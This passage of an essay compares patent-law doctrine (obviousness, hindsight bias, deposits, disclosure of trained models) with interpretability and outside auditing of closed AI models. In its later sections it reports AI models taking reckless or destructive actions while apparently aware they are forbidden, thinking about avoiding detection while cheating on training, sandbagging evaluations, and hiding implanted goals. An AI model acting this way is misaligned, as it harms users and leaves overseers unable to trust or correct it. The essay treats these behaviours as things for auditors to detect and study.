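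None of this specifies how much an invention must differ from the prior art. Mandel, in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, points out that neither Congress nor the higher courts have ever defined "obvious". Negligence law is more precise. Under one well-known formula, people are careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Obviousness has no such formula, and in the plough case the Supreme Court examined the facts closely and then simply stated its conclusion. The judges already knew what Graham had done when they wrote, as Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen note, that a skilled person "would immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did".

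### The adjustable pedal in KSR v. Teleflex

The U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007) concerned a patent on an accelerator pedal. In older cars, the pedal pulls a cable that opens the throttle. In the 1990s, carmakers increasingly used computers to control the throttle, which required an electronic sensor to detect the pedal's position. Inventors had separately designed pedals that slide forward or back to suit drivers of different heights. An inventor named Engelgau patented a combination of the two, an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor attached to its support. The sensor responds to a pivot that stays in place when the driver adjusts the pedal.

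Other people had already designed all the parts.

| Earlier design | What it taught |
|---|---|
| Asano | An adjustable pedal with a pivot that stays fixed |
| The '936 patent | Detect the pedal's position at the pedal, not in the engine |
| Smith | Mount the sensor on a fixed part, so that its wires do not chafe |
| Rixon | An adjustable pedal with a sensor in the footpad, whose wires did chafe |
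| The '068 patent and some Chevrolet trucks | A separate sensor that fits onto an existing pedal |

The patent office had rejected a broader version of Engelgau's claim as obvious. It allowed the narrower version because of the fixed pivot, but Engelgau had not told the office about Asano, and the examiner did not consider it. Teleflex, which held the exclusive licence to Engelgau's patent, sued the parts supplier KSR after KSR added a sensor to one of its own adjustable pedals.

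The trial judge found the patent claim obvious, but the Federal Circuit reversed under its "teaching, suggestion or motivation" test, which treats a combination of known parts as obvious only if something in the prior art, the problem or the skilled person's knowledge would have prompted someone to combine them. The test is sensible, because nearly every invention combines existing things, and listing the parts doesn't show that anyone would have thought to combine them. But the Federal Circuit applied it very strictly. Asano wanted to keep the force needed to press the pedal constant, while Engelgau wanted a simpler, smaller and cheaper electronic pedal, so the court concluded that Asano would not have prompted anyone working on Engelgau's problem to combine the parts.

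The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, keeping the idea behind the test but rejecting its use as a rigid rule. Any need known in the field can be a reason to combine two things, even if the inventor had a different need in mind. Familiar objects often have uses beyond their original purpose, and a skilled person can fit several patents together "like pieces of a puzzle". The Court also noted that people in many fields rarely write about obvious combinations, and that market demand may influence designs more than publications do. Strictly requiring written hints could therefore let someone patent a step that nobody had thought worth publishing.

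The Federal Circuit had also treated as irrelevant whether the combination was "obvious to try". The Supreme Court held that this can matter, because when there is pressure to solve a problem and only a limited number of known, predictable solutions, a skilled person has good reason to try them, and success may be the product of ordinary skill.

The skilled person in this case had a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience in the industry, and knew about pedal control systems. Carmakers were moving to computer-controlled throttles, so this designer had a reason to add a sensor to a pedal like Asano's. The '936 patent would have suggested putting the sensor at the pedal, and Smith, together with the chafing wires in Rixon, would have suggested putting it on a part that does not move. The most obvious fixed part was the pivot. The designer needed some creativity to combine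 these ideas, since no single document described the whole design, but the Court thought this creativity was ordinary.

Predictability also mattered. The Court contrasted the pedal with a battery from another 1966 case, whose inventor had used known materials for the electrodes despite published warnings about the risks. The battery was not obvious because it worked unexpectedly well. A machine that combined a known paving machine with a known heater was obvious because each part did just what it would have done alone.

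The Court's account of the pedal designer's reasoning is persuasive, but the judges already knew which design that reasoning had to reach, so they could pick out the helpful documents from everything a designer might have read. The Court recognised this danger of hindsight, and refused to treat Asano as a poor starting point merely because Engelgau's design was better. However, it held that the danger did not justify rules that prevented courts from using common sense.

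### Mandel's experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once you know it happened. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, reported the first experiment on this bias in patent law. Mock jurors read about a field, its prior art and a problem an inventor was trying to solve. Mandel based the scenarios on real patents whose obviousness had been disputed in court, and chose inventions that lay people could easily understand.

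Participants in the "foresight" condition judged obviousness without knowing what the inventor had come up with. Those in the "hindsight" condition read the same text plus one sentence that revealed the invention. The results below combine two identical studies for the baseball product.

| Invention | Called it obvious without knowing the invention | Called it obvious after learning the invention |
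|---|---|---|
| A product for teaching baseball | 34% | 71% |
| A fishing lure | 23% | 54% |

Both differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), and one sentence was enough to turn a minority view into a majority one. Mandel considers the bias larger than in other legal judgments, where studies found that 24 to 34 per cent of people changed their decision. The baseball product's difference of 37 percentage points is above that range, but the fishing lure's 31 points are within it. According to the 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), participants who called an invention obvious were also more confident if they already knew what it was.

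The experiments do not establish whether either invention was obvious. Part of the difference between the two groups might come from their slightly different tasks, since people who don't know the invention can only judge whether some solution would have been obvious. Lay people judging a fishing lure may also behave differently from engineers judging a circuit board.

Mandel also tested the legal remedies. None of the hindsight warnings to jurors, the Graham inquiries, or the teaching, suggestion or motivation test significantly reduced the bias, and evidence such as commercial success did not eliminate it. But in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel found no sign that the teaching, suggestion or motivation test led to the wrong decisions its critics alleged, and recommended keeping it, partly because it might help with complex technology. On this evidence, *KSR* relaxed a safeguard that had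 not been shown to work, at least for simple inventions. Mandel proposed splitting the decision into two stages so that, for example, people could judge how difficult the problem was before learning how the inventor had solved it.

Knowing too much also makes it hard to judge what other people will understand. Mandel cites a study in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes. They expected listeners to recognise half the tunes, but the listeners recognised only 3 per cent. The tappers presumably overestimated because they could hear the melody in their heads. Researchers who have spent months on a circuit could similarly overestimate how clear their description of it is to others.

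Technical training may not be enough to solve these problems. When Mandel compared decisions by the patent office and the federal courts, people in similar positions often reached different conclusions about obviousness. Technically trained decision-makers may have been slightly less prone to hindsight, but the results did not support the idea that they were better at taking the skilled person's point of view.

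### A baseline for explanations

By the author's own analogy, obviousness suggests two safeguards for interpretability. The first is a baseline: an explanation should tell the reader something a competent person with existing tools would not already have said. The second is a check that readers aren't accepting an explanation only because they have seen the answer.

The Graham inquiries are easy to apply to explanations. The prior art is the published findings and the tools that people already use, such as prompting the model or training a probe. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property in a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is negative. The difference from the prior art is what the new explanation lets readers predict or do that these tools do not. The level of skill determines how well the reader would use the tools.

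Explanation utility compares readers who have an explanation with readers who have nothing. A baseline makes the comparison harder:

Added value = P(correct prediction | ordinary tools and explanation) − P(correct prediction | ordinary tools)

Suppose four groups of auditors each predict whether a model will answer or decline 200 new questions. The numbers are invented.

| What the auditors have | Correct predictions |
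|---|---|
| Nothing | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| The written explanation | 144 of 200 (72%) |
| An hour trying questions on the model | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Both the hour and the explanation | 154 of 200 (77%) |

The explanation utility is 0.14, but the added value is only 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.10 for samples of this size. The auditors could have learned nearly as much by asking the model questions. An explanation's added value depends on the task, however. This one might add much more if the auditors had to predict what happens when engineers suppress a particular feature, because they would learn almost nothing about that from an hour of ordinary conversation with the model.

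*KSR* suggests that the baseline reader should be able to combine tools. If any competent researcher would have trained a probe for a behaviour and then ablated what it found, the baseline should include both steps. A developer who argues that its finding is new because nobody has published a probe for this behaviour in this model is making an argument that resembles the Federal Circuit's strict search for a written hint. But interpretability is unpredictable, so a method that was obvious to try may still give a result nobody could have foreseen.

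The baseline should also include earlier work. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected individual neurons in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and found some that tracked quotation marks and brackets. Between 2016 and 2019, others used probes and found a great deal of information about grammatical categories, word roles and sentence length in models' activations. So the "quote detector" neuron that Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 was not surprising. Their account of the circuit that uses it added more. A creative reader might have guessed parts of that circuit in advance, but Mandel's results are a reason to distrust anyone who claims, after seeing the diagram, that they would have done so.

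Sparse autoencoders have often failed to beat simpler tools, as with Google DeepMind's detectors and the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are good evidence that the autoencoders added little to existing tools for those tasks, but they don't show that the features describe the model falsely. They also don't test one of the main reasons for using an autoencoder, which is that it might reveal a property nobody was looking for, whereas a probe can find only properties somebody has thought of and labelled.

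Careful prompting is a strong baseline for controlling a model's behavior, so someone who wants a chatbot to be more polite should probably use a prompt. But the prompt does not explain where the chatbot's rudeness came from. Finding the cause requires comparing explanations with other explanations.

The outside evidence that courts use has counterparts in interpretability too. If several teams had tried and failed to explain a behaviour, a successful explanation probably adds something. Experts' predictions are also useful if recorded before the experiment. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes, and found that it does. Their mistaken expectation is better evidence that the finding was informative than readers calling it interesting afterwards.

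### Labels that look right in hindsight

Feature labels are prone to hindsight bias because people, or other models, write them after looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Suppose a feature is most active on a legal contract, a wedding invitation and a letter from a bank. Someone labels it "formal language", and the next reader looks at the same texts and agrees. But the reader might also have agreed with "future obligations" or "documents with names and dates".

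Mandel's design could be adapted to test this. One group of readers would see each feature's texts with its real label, and another would see the same texts with a label from a different feature. If the first group said that 80 per cent of the labels fitted and the second said 55 per cent, much of the apparent fit would come from the readers' willingness to find a connection. A harder test would give readers only the label and some new texts, and ask them to predict which texts activate the feature. These readers would be in the foresight condition, and a vague label would help them little.

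Researchers can also fool themselves by searching through millions of features. Suppose a model declines 10 of 20 questions, and a researcher looks for a feature that is active on those 10 and no others. A feature that was active on each question at random, with a probability of one half, would match this pattern about once in a million times (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If all 30 million features in the tool Lindsey and colleagues used behaved this way, about 29 would match by chance. The researcher could label any of them "refusal", and all 20 examples would appear to confirm the label.

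Real features are not independent, and most are active much less than half the time, so the true number could be very different, but the remedy is the same. The researcher should test the chosen features on 20 new questions, where the chance that any of the 29 would match perfectly again by luck is about 1 in 36,000. She could also shuffle the record of which questions the model declined and repeat the whole search many times. If the shuffled data often produces an equally good match, the original label is not evidence of anything in the model.

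A network with random weights provides a broader control. The experimenter applies the same interpretability method, and the same standard for a good label, to an untrained network of the same design. This network has learned nothing, so any features that look meaningful must come from the texts, the method or the reader's imagination. The explanation methods that gave the same output after experimenters randomised a model's weights failed a similar test.

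Their failure does not show that every method is unreliable, or that all features in trained models are illusions. Even a random network responds differently to different words, because each word enters it as a different set of numbers. A feature that detects the word "Texas" in a random network may be real, but we learn nothing from it about what training does. By contrast, replacing the "Texas" features in Claude changed which state capital it named, and a random network contains no information about state capitals.

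The important figure is how much better the trained model does than the control. Suppose 350 of 500 features in a trained model get a label that passes the test, compared with 300 of 500 in a random network. A developer who reported only the 70 per cent would mislead readers, because the random network scored 60 per cent. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 16. Some of the trained model's features probably come from training, but the labels alone don't show which ones.

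Hindsight can also make a good explanation look worthless. A reader who learns that a model declines to answer by default may say this was obvious, as Mandel's participants did with the fishing lure. Anyone who wants to measure what an explanation adds should therefore ask readers to write down their own explanation and predictions before they see the new one.

### When an unsurprising explanation is enough

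The patent analogy has an important limit. Obvious inventions can't be patented because the public would have had them anyway, and a patent would let one person restrict their use. An explanation of a model doesn't restrict anyone, so if it is true but unsurprising, at worst someone has wasted time on it.

An auditor may even be hoping for an unsurprising result. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that a bank's model doesn't use postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity. She runs an intervention test that a model passes 95 per cent of the time if it does not use them this way, and 10 per cent of the time if it does. The model passes. Bayes' rule gives her new level of confidence:

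P(no proxy | pass) = (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.988

She expected a pass with a probability of 86.5 per cent, so the result hardly surprised her. It carried about 0.2 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. But it cut her risk of wrongly clearing the model from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, which could easily decide whether she signs the report.

It therefore helps to distinguish an explanation's novelty, informativeness and adequacy. An explanation is novel if the field did not already know it. It is informative to the extent that it tells a particular reader more than she already knew or could easily have found out. It is adequate if it is faithful enough, and supports the interpretability claim well enough, for what the reader needs to do.

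| Explanation | Novel? | Informative? | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early layers of an image model detect edges | No, researchers reported this in 2014 | Barely, for a specialist | Yes, if tests on this model confirm it and the reader needs to know nothing more |
| A bank's model does not use postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity | No, if this is what everyone expected | Somewhat | Yes, if the tests cover the relevant applicants |
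| Claude plans some of its rhymes | Yes | Yes | For "it can plan", but not for "it always plans" |
| A striking label for a feature, with no test on new texts | Perhaps | Nobody can tell yet | No |

A baseline is most useful when someone wants credit for an explanation as well as the information in it. A developer who asks a regulator to accept its interpretability work in place of ordinary safety tests, or asks a customer to pay extra for it, should show that the work reveals something those tests would miss. An auditor who only wants to know whether the bank discriminates can use any method that gives her a reliable answer. If the cheapest is a simple probe followed by an intervention, she has no reason to reject it because it isn't new.

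## What outsiders must be given to check claims about closed models

Probes and interventions require access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the most capable models do not give the public. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5. It reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the company's interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive". A skilled outsider could follow every step of such an analysis but could not repeat it without access to the model's activations. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

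A clearer write-up would not solve this problem. Patent offices have faced a similar problem with living organisms, because inventors often cannot describe an organism well enough for others to obtain it.

### Depositing what words cannot convey

WIPO's *Introduction to the Budapest Treaty*, a guide from the UN agency for intellectual property, gives the example of an inventor who isolates a microorganism from soil and improves it by mutation and selection. Even a careful description of these steps could not guarantee that someone else would get the same strain from another soil sample. Patent offices in a growing number of countries therefore began to require or recommend that inventors deposit the organism itself with a culture collection, which stores it and supplies samples.

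By the early 1970s, the rules on which collections counted were so vague that some inventors deposited the same organism in several countries to be safe. The Budapest Treaty, adopted in 1977 and in force since 1980, lets a single deposit serve for every member state. WIPO's *Summary of the Budapest Treaty* counts 53 recognised collections as of February 2026. They must store each organism for at least 30 years and for at least five years after the latest request for a sample. If a collection can no longer supply the organism, the inventor can deposit it again and keep the original date.

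National or regional law determines who may have a sample. In Europe, anyone entitled to inspect the patent file can normally request one once the application is published, according to xepc.eu's copy of the European Patent Office's guidelines, *GL A IV 4.4 Requests for samples of biological material*. A competitor could therefore get the organism before the inventor has a patent. To prevent this, applicants can choose the "expert solution" in the EPO's *Rule 32*, which lets only an independent expert receive a sample until the office grants the patent. If the application fails, the restriction lasts for twenty years from the filing date.

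The person who wants the sample nominates the expert, so the inventor cannot pick a sympathetic one. The EPO's *Decision of the President of the European Patent Office* (2017) requires the expert to have enough practical experience in biotechnology, have access to the right equipment, and keep the samples from third parties. The weak point is independence, because experts declare on a form that they know of no conflict of interest and the office does not have to check.

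A model's weights resemble the soil organism, because training again with the same code and data can produce a different model. But the weights are also the developer's main product, and someone who stole a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A deposit system for frontier models would therefore permanently need something like the expert solution, which patent law uses mainly as a temporary measure.

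### What machine-learning patents have had to disclose

A deposited organism supplements a patent's written description but does not replace it. Decisions on machine-learning patents show how much the description must contain when the invention is a trained model.

The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0161/18* (2020) concerned a method of measuring how much blood the heart pumps, in which a neural network would convert a blood pressure curve measured away from the heart into the equivalent pressure in the aorta. The applicant wrote that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, body types and states of health, but did not specify suitable input data or provide even one usable dataset. The board held that a skilled person could not repeat the training. It also refused to count the network's claimed precision as an improvement over earlier methods, because the application did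 not show that the network had been adapted to this task. The applicant never answered the board's objections, so the board's reasoning was not tested against the best opposing arguments.

The patent owner did argue back in the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1669/21* (2024). The patent covered a way of calculating wear in the heat-resistant lining of vessels that hold molten metal. Steelmakers would collect data on the lining, the metal and the production process, and use them to build a "computational model". The patent mentioned a neural network but did not describe its structure or activation functions, or how the network would learn.

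Many of the inputs were broad categories, such as "material properties" and "metallurgical parameters". For quantities that change during production, such as temperature, the patent did not specify whether to record values throughout or only an average. The owner replied that a skilled person would choose sensible measurements and that training would give irrelevant ones little weight. The board accepted that a skilled person could pick a plausible set. But even if training filtered out irrelevant inputs, it could not make up for a missing important one, and the patent contained no worked example showing that any set was good enough.

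The owner also suggested training the model on data from a steelworks' normal operation. The opponent pointed out that steelworks try to keep conditions constant, so these data would vary little. The board thought a model might learn coincidences from them, and concluded that exploring the possibilities across the whole patent claim would take an extensive research programme.

The patent owner also argued that only someone who wanted to know how each input caused wear would need a research programme. The board replied that building the model already took an unreasonable amount of work, even without a causal explanation. This fits the general rule that inventors need not explain why an invention works. The patent failed because it did not tell readers how to build a working model.

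US decisions are more mixed. *Disclosing the undisclosable* (Rao and Hopfinger, 2026) reviews three by the US patent office's appeal board. Two concerned written description, a separate requirement that the specification show the inventor really had the invention. The third, *Lev*, concerned enablement.

| Decision | What the applicant disclosed | What the board found missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
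| *Kirti* (2021), sorting users into groups | Type of model, training method, training inputs and desired outputs | Nothing essential | Passed |
| *Allen* (2021), editing a patient's list of medicines | The desired result, and a remark that experts or machine learning could set the weights | The algorithm, and how to generate, weight and compare the scores | Failed |
| *Lev* (2024), detecting anomalies with a known type of neural network | The general type of network and a way of manipulating the data | Details of the network and its training, and any working example | Failed |

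In *Kirti*, the applicant could leave the choice of model to the reader because any ordinary classifier would do. In *Allen*, the applicant had to explain the scoring because it was the new part. *Lev* was stricter, as the board refused to let the applicant treat the network as a black box even though more than 10,000 academic search results mentioned that type of network. The examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the network's layout, its parameters and the loss function, which measures its errors during training.

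Bhattacharyya, Distefano and Horn find European patent standards stricter than US ones. They describe three applications that the European boards refused although the US office had granted the corresponding patents. One possible reason is that the US office assumes a more creative skilled person than the European one does. Applicants in Europe usually don't have to hand over the training data, but they must describe it well enough for someone else to repeat the training.

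The patent attorneys Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl write in *Shedding light on the black box* that an applicant needs to fill a gap only where the skilled person's usual approach would not lead to a working solution. One of their examples is a Google patent application on training a small model to copy a larger one's outputs. The application failed because it did not indicate how to influence the copy's accuracy or what accuracy to expect. The same information would be useful for the simplified substitute models that researchers build when they trace circuits.

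An auditor checking a mechanism needs the model itself, and the inputs and tools behind each interpretability claim. She may not need to know the training data at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. That description would probably be too vague for a European patent on the training process, but a system card isn't meant to let readers train the model.

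### Four ways to let outsiders check a closed model

Developers could give outsiders something to test without publishing the weights of their best models. The comparison below is the author's own.

| Arrangement | Who can check what | Cost in security and trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight test cases | Anyone can test the method on a different, public model | Low, unless the method itself is secret |
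| Structured access | Approved auditors can repeat and vary experiments on the closed model | Moderate, because internal data leaves the model and attackers may exploit the connection |
| Confidential review | Auditors bound to secrecy can inspect records, code and unpublished results | Moderate, because more people learn the secrets, but the weights stay where they are |
| Deposit with a third party | Auditors can test the exact version, even after the developer retires it | High, because another complete copy of the weights exists |

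Open-weight test cases are the easiest option for a company to provide. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The company released its code and an online version for several open models, so outsiders can learn how often the tool's descriptions are right on those models. They still can't check the company's findings about its closed models, such as that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task.

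With structured access, auditors send prompts, receive activations and request interventions while the weights remain on the developer's computers. Auditors therefore have to trust that the developer is running the version it reported on. The developer could reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file.

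Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal suggest combining such a hash with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model. They think this could satisfy patent law's enablement requirement, but that seems too optimistic, because the proof doesn't show anyone how to build the model. It could, however, assure an auditor that an experiment was run on the right model.

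Confidential review of a developer's records can uncover problems that repeating an experiment would miss. Suppose a developer tried twelve analyses and published the only one that supported its interpretability claim. An auditor who repeated that analysis would get the published result, while one who read the records would learn about the other eleven. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises.

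A deposit would be most useful for claims that people rely on for a long time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. A deposited version would let a court investigate a developer's claims about it years later. Bonadio and colleagues propose that patent applicants confidentially deposit weights, cleaned training data or a runnable "black box" with the patent office.

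Running a frontier model, however, takes a lot of computing power, and guarding it takes much better security than most archives have. The depositary should probably run experiments for auditors and never issue copies of the model. It would also need the features, prompts and settings behind each interpretability claim, because auditors could not use the deposit to check the claim without them.

For most interpretability claims, the best compromise seems to be structured access, which lets auditors test the finding, combined with confidential review, which lets them see how the developer selected it.

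### What auditors find with different access

Researchers can measure the value of access only if they know what the auditors are supposed to find. In auditing games, such as the 2025 search for a hidden objective run by Marks and colleagues, the researchers plant it themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this on a larger scale, with 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it.

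The auditor was an AI agent, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts asking the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
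| Chat, plus many prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not use the model's internals, but they needed a second AI model to write varied prompts and more access than a normal chat window gives. A developer could therefore help auditors considerably by giving them more ways to prompt the model, which is less risky than giving them its weights.

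Access to internals helped with some models. The average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent where researchers had implanted the behaviour using documents that described it and had used the weaker of two methods to discourage confessions. It stayed at about 34 per cent where they had used example conversations instead of the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce relevant evidence that the agent ignored or misread. A more skilled auditor might have learned more from the same access, so the results don't show that internal access has little value in general.

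Auditors may also lack information that the developer has. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which some models deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. To imitate the position of external evaluators, the organisers did not tell the auditing team which models were underperforming or how the models had been trained. They also barred the team from trying to identify the original models, because comparing the two versions would have made the task easier. The team could compare the models only with a weaker one that it knew to be harmless. A real developer usually has earlier versions of its model, and sharing them could give auditors a useful comparison.

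Hidden behaviours that researchers implant may be easier to detect than those that arise on their own. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours in ordinary models. For example, a short piece of code produced random numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma 3 27B reported the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake only once in 30 responses.

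The researchers then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. All three had helped auditors find implanted behaviours in earlier games, but none improved the agents' predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool explicitly described the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change altered the model's behaviour.

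Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents intervene on the model, because an intervention could have nearly revealed the answer. Their study is therefore not evidence against ablation or steering. It does suggest that an auditor who can read activations but cannot run experiments may learn little about what causes a behaviour. It also gives reason to be cautious about open-weight test cases, because a tool that finds planted secrets in a public model may not explain a closed model's natural behaviour.

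Changing prompts and counting the results cost the researchers about $1 to $2 for a complete investigation. But this method tests interpretability claims only through behaviour, and a statement that a model is "aware" of something is about its internal state.

### Testing whether Claude Mythos 5 is "aware"

An outsider checking Anthropic's statement about Claude Mythos 5 would first need to know what the company meant, because each possible meaning requires different evidence. The statement could mean that features associated with wrongdoing are active while the model takes a reckless action, that the model represents its own action as forbidden, or that this information can influence what it does next.

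*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes features with labels such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" and "avoiding suspicion". Such labels are prone to hindsight bias. Assuming the analysis of Mythos 5 also relied on features, a skilled outsider would need the following to test it.

| What the outsider needs | Why |
|---|---|
| The version of the model that Anthropic analysed, and any later version the statement covers | Further training may change what a feature responds to |
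| The features, their labels, and the tool that found them | A newly trained tool may find different features |
| A definition of "aware", with a pass mark fixed in advance | Otherwise almost any related feature could count |
| The transcripts of reckless actions, and how the company chose them | The published cases may be the clearest ones |
| Transcripts of similar actions that the user had permitted | A feature may respond to the action and not to its being forbidden |
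| Permission to record activations and to suppress or strengthen features | Reading a feature does not show whether the model uses it |

The permitted actions matter most for the second meaning. Suppose the outsider collects 100 cases in which the model deletes files without permission and 100 in which it has permission. If the supposed awareness features are active in 90 of the first group and 85 of the second, they are probably responding to deletion. The difference of 5 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −4 to 14. If they are instead active in 90 of the first group and 20 of the second, they distinguish forbidden deletions from permitted ones, but they might still be reacting to words such as "do not delete" in the instructions. The outsider should therefore vary the wording too.

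The outsider could test whether the information affects the model's choices by suppressing the features and seeing whether reckless actions become more or less common. Anthropic ran a related experiment on Claude Mythos Preview that inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated. A change in behaviour would be good evidence of influence only if suppressing unrelated features to the same extent had no similar effect.

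None of these experiments would show that the model is consciously aware, but the company's claim as worded does not depend on that. The company might say more precisely that "features that distinguish forbidden from permitted actions were active in most of the reckless actions we examined". An outsider with structured access could test this claim, and it would give someone who had never seen a feature a better idea of what the company had found.

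### What developers must give regulators

Current laws require developers to disclose a good deal, but mostly not to the kind of outsider who could carry out these experiments.

| Rules | What the developer provides | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Architecture, size, training process and data, on request | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
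| EU AI Act, information for businesses | The model's abilities, limits and technical requirements | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| EU AI Act, training summary | A general summary of the training content | The public, including copyright holders |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | A report on serious risks and the measures against them | The AI Office |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A published safety framework, and a report when a new model is released | The public |
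| The same act, incident reports | Notice of critical safety incidents | California's emergency services office |

The EU's rules distinguish between expert and lay readers more clearly than California's. The AI Office is entitled to far more detail than the public, and the law protects the confidentiality of what it receives. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and fine developers. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model for this through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code.

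This power comes closest to a legal right to check an interpretability claim, but only the Commission can use it, so it does not help a university researcher who doubts a system card. The rules also do not require a developer to explain a model's mechanisms. But if a developer uses a mechanistic explanation as evidence that a risk is low, the Commission would have good reason to ask for the experiments behind it.

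The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should generally use independent external evaluators. California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it lets them remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Readers can therefore learn that an outside test took place without being able to repeat it.

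Anthropic engages external evaluators under a single compliance framework for both sets of rules. It reports in the September system card that it ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers received versions of the model with and without training to avoid harm. This access can reveal dangerous abilities that don't appear in the public version, but testing an interpretability claim would also require access to the model's internals.

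### Whether an auditor can stand in for the public

If only a few approved people can check these claims, everyone else has to trust those people. One objection to this arrangement is that a private auditor's understanding is no substitute for the public's, since the public bears much of the risk and has little say in what the auditor examines.

*For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025), an essay on interpreting language models, warns that interpretability work done for a company may end up serving its profits. A critic who publishes an unexpected error may simply help the company correct its next model, while questions that don't lead to a product improvement, such as whether to deploy the model at all, may get no attention.

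The public already relies on experts to check things it can't examine, such as companies' accounts and food safety. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not be enough for frontier AI, because many details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation. They propose that auditors publish a summarised or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits, but this doesn't make the comparison with other industries wrong.

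Auditors' independence is important. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that they wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But they say the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the developer.

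The European expert solution suggests that letting the doubter choose the expert would be a further safeguard. In one version, a consumer group or university that challenged an interpretability claim could nominate a qualified auditor, and an independent body would check the auditor's skills, security arrangements and conflicts of interest. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as a link to a competitor, but could not choose the auditor. The cost could fall to the challenger, a regulator or a fund that all large developers paid into.

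An auditor appointed in this way could reasonably answer a technical question on the public's behalf, such as whether certain features distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones. Most people could not judge that even with access to the model's weights. But whether a model that knowingly breaks rules in rare cases is safe enough to release depends partly on which risks are acceptable, and an auditor's technical skill gives her no special authority to decide that. The public would need a plain account of what she tested, what she found and what the developer did not let her see.

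## Skilled readers that are AI systems

In several of the experiments on access to closed models, the auditors were AI agents, so the question of whether an auditor's understanding can stand in for the public's now applies to AI systems too. Patent lawyers are debating a similar change. In patent law, the skilled person is a hypothetical worker with the ordinary abilities of people in the field. Chemists and engineers increasingly use AI in their ordinary work, so the skilled person may have to be someone who uses it too.

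### How AI tools change the skilled person

Suppose a patent claims 500 molecules as treatments for a disease, but only 20 of them work. Without AI, a chemist would have to make and test most of the 500 to find the 20. With a published model that ranks molecules by their likely effect, the chemist might find them after testing 40. A specification that once left the reader too much work could then be adequate. But if the model was available before the inventor applied, other chemists could have used it to find the same molecules, so the invention is more likely to be obvious.

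US courts have started to treat machine learning as a tool available to the skilled person. In *AliveCor v. Apple*, a 2025 health-technology case that Ni (2026) discusses in *The Struggling Hypothetical*, the Federal Circuit accepted that the skilled person could use machine learning generally, including for purposes that the earlier documents did not mention. Ni reasons that a skilled person in drug research could arguably use any published machine-learning algorithm.

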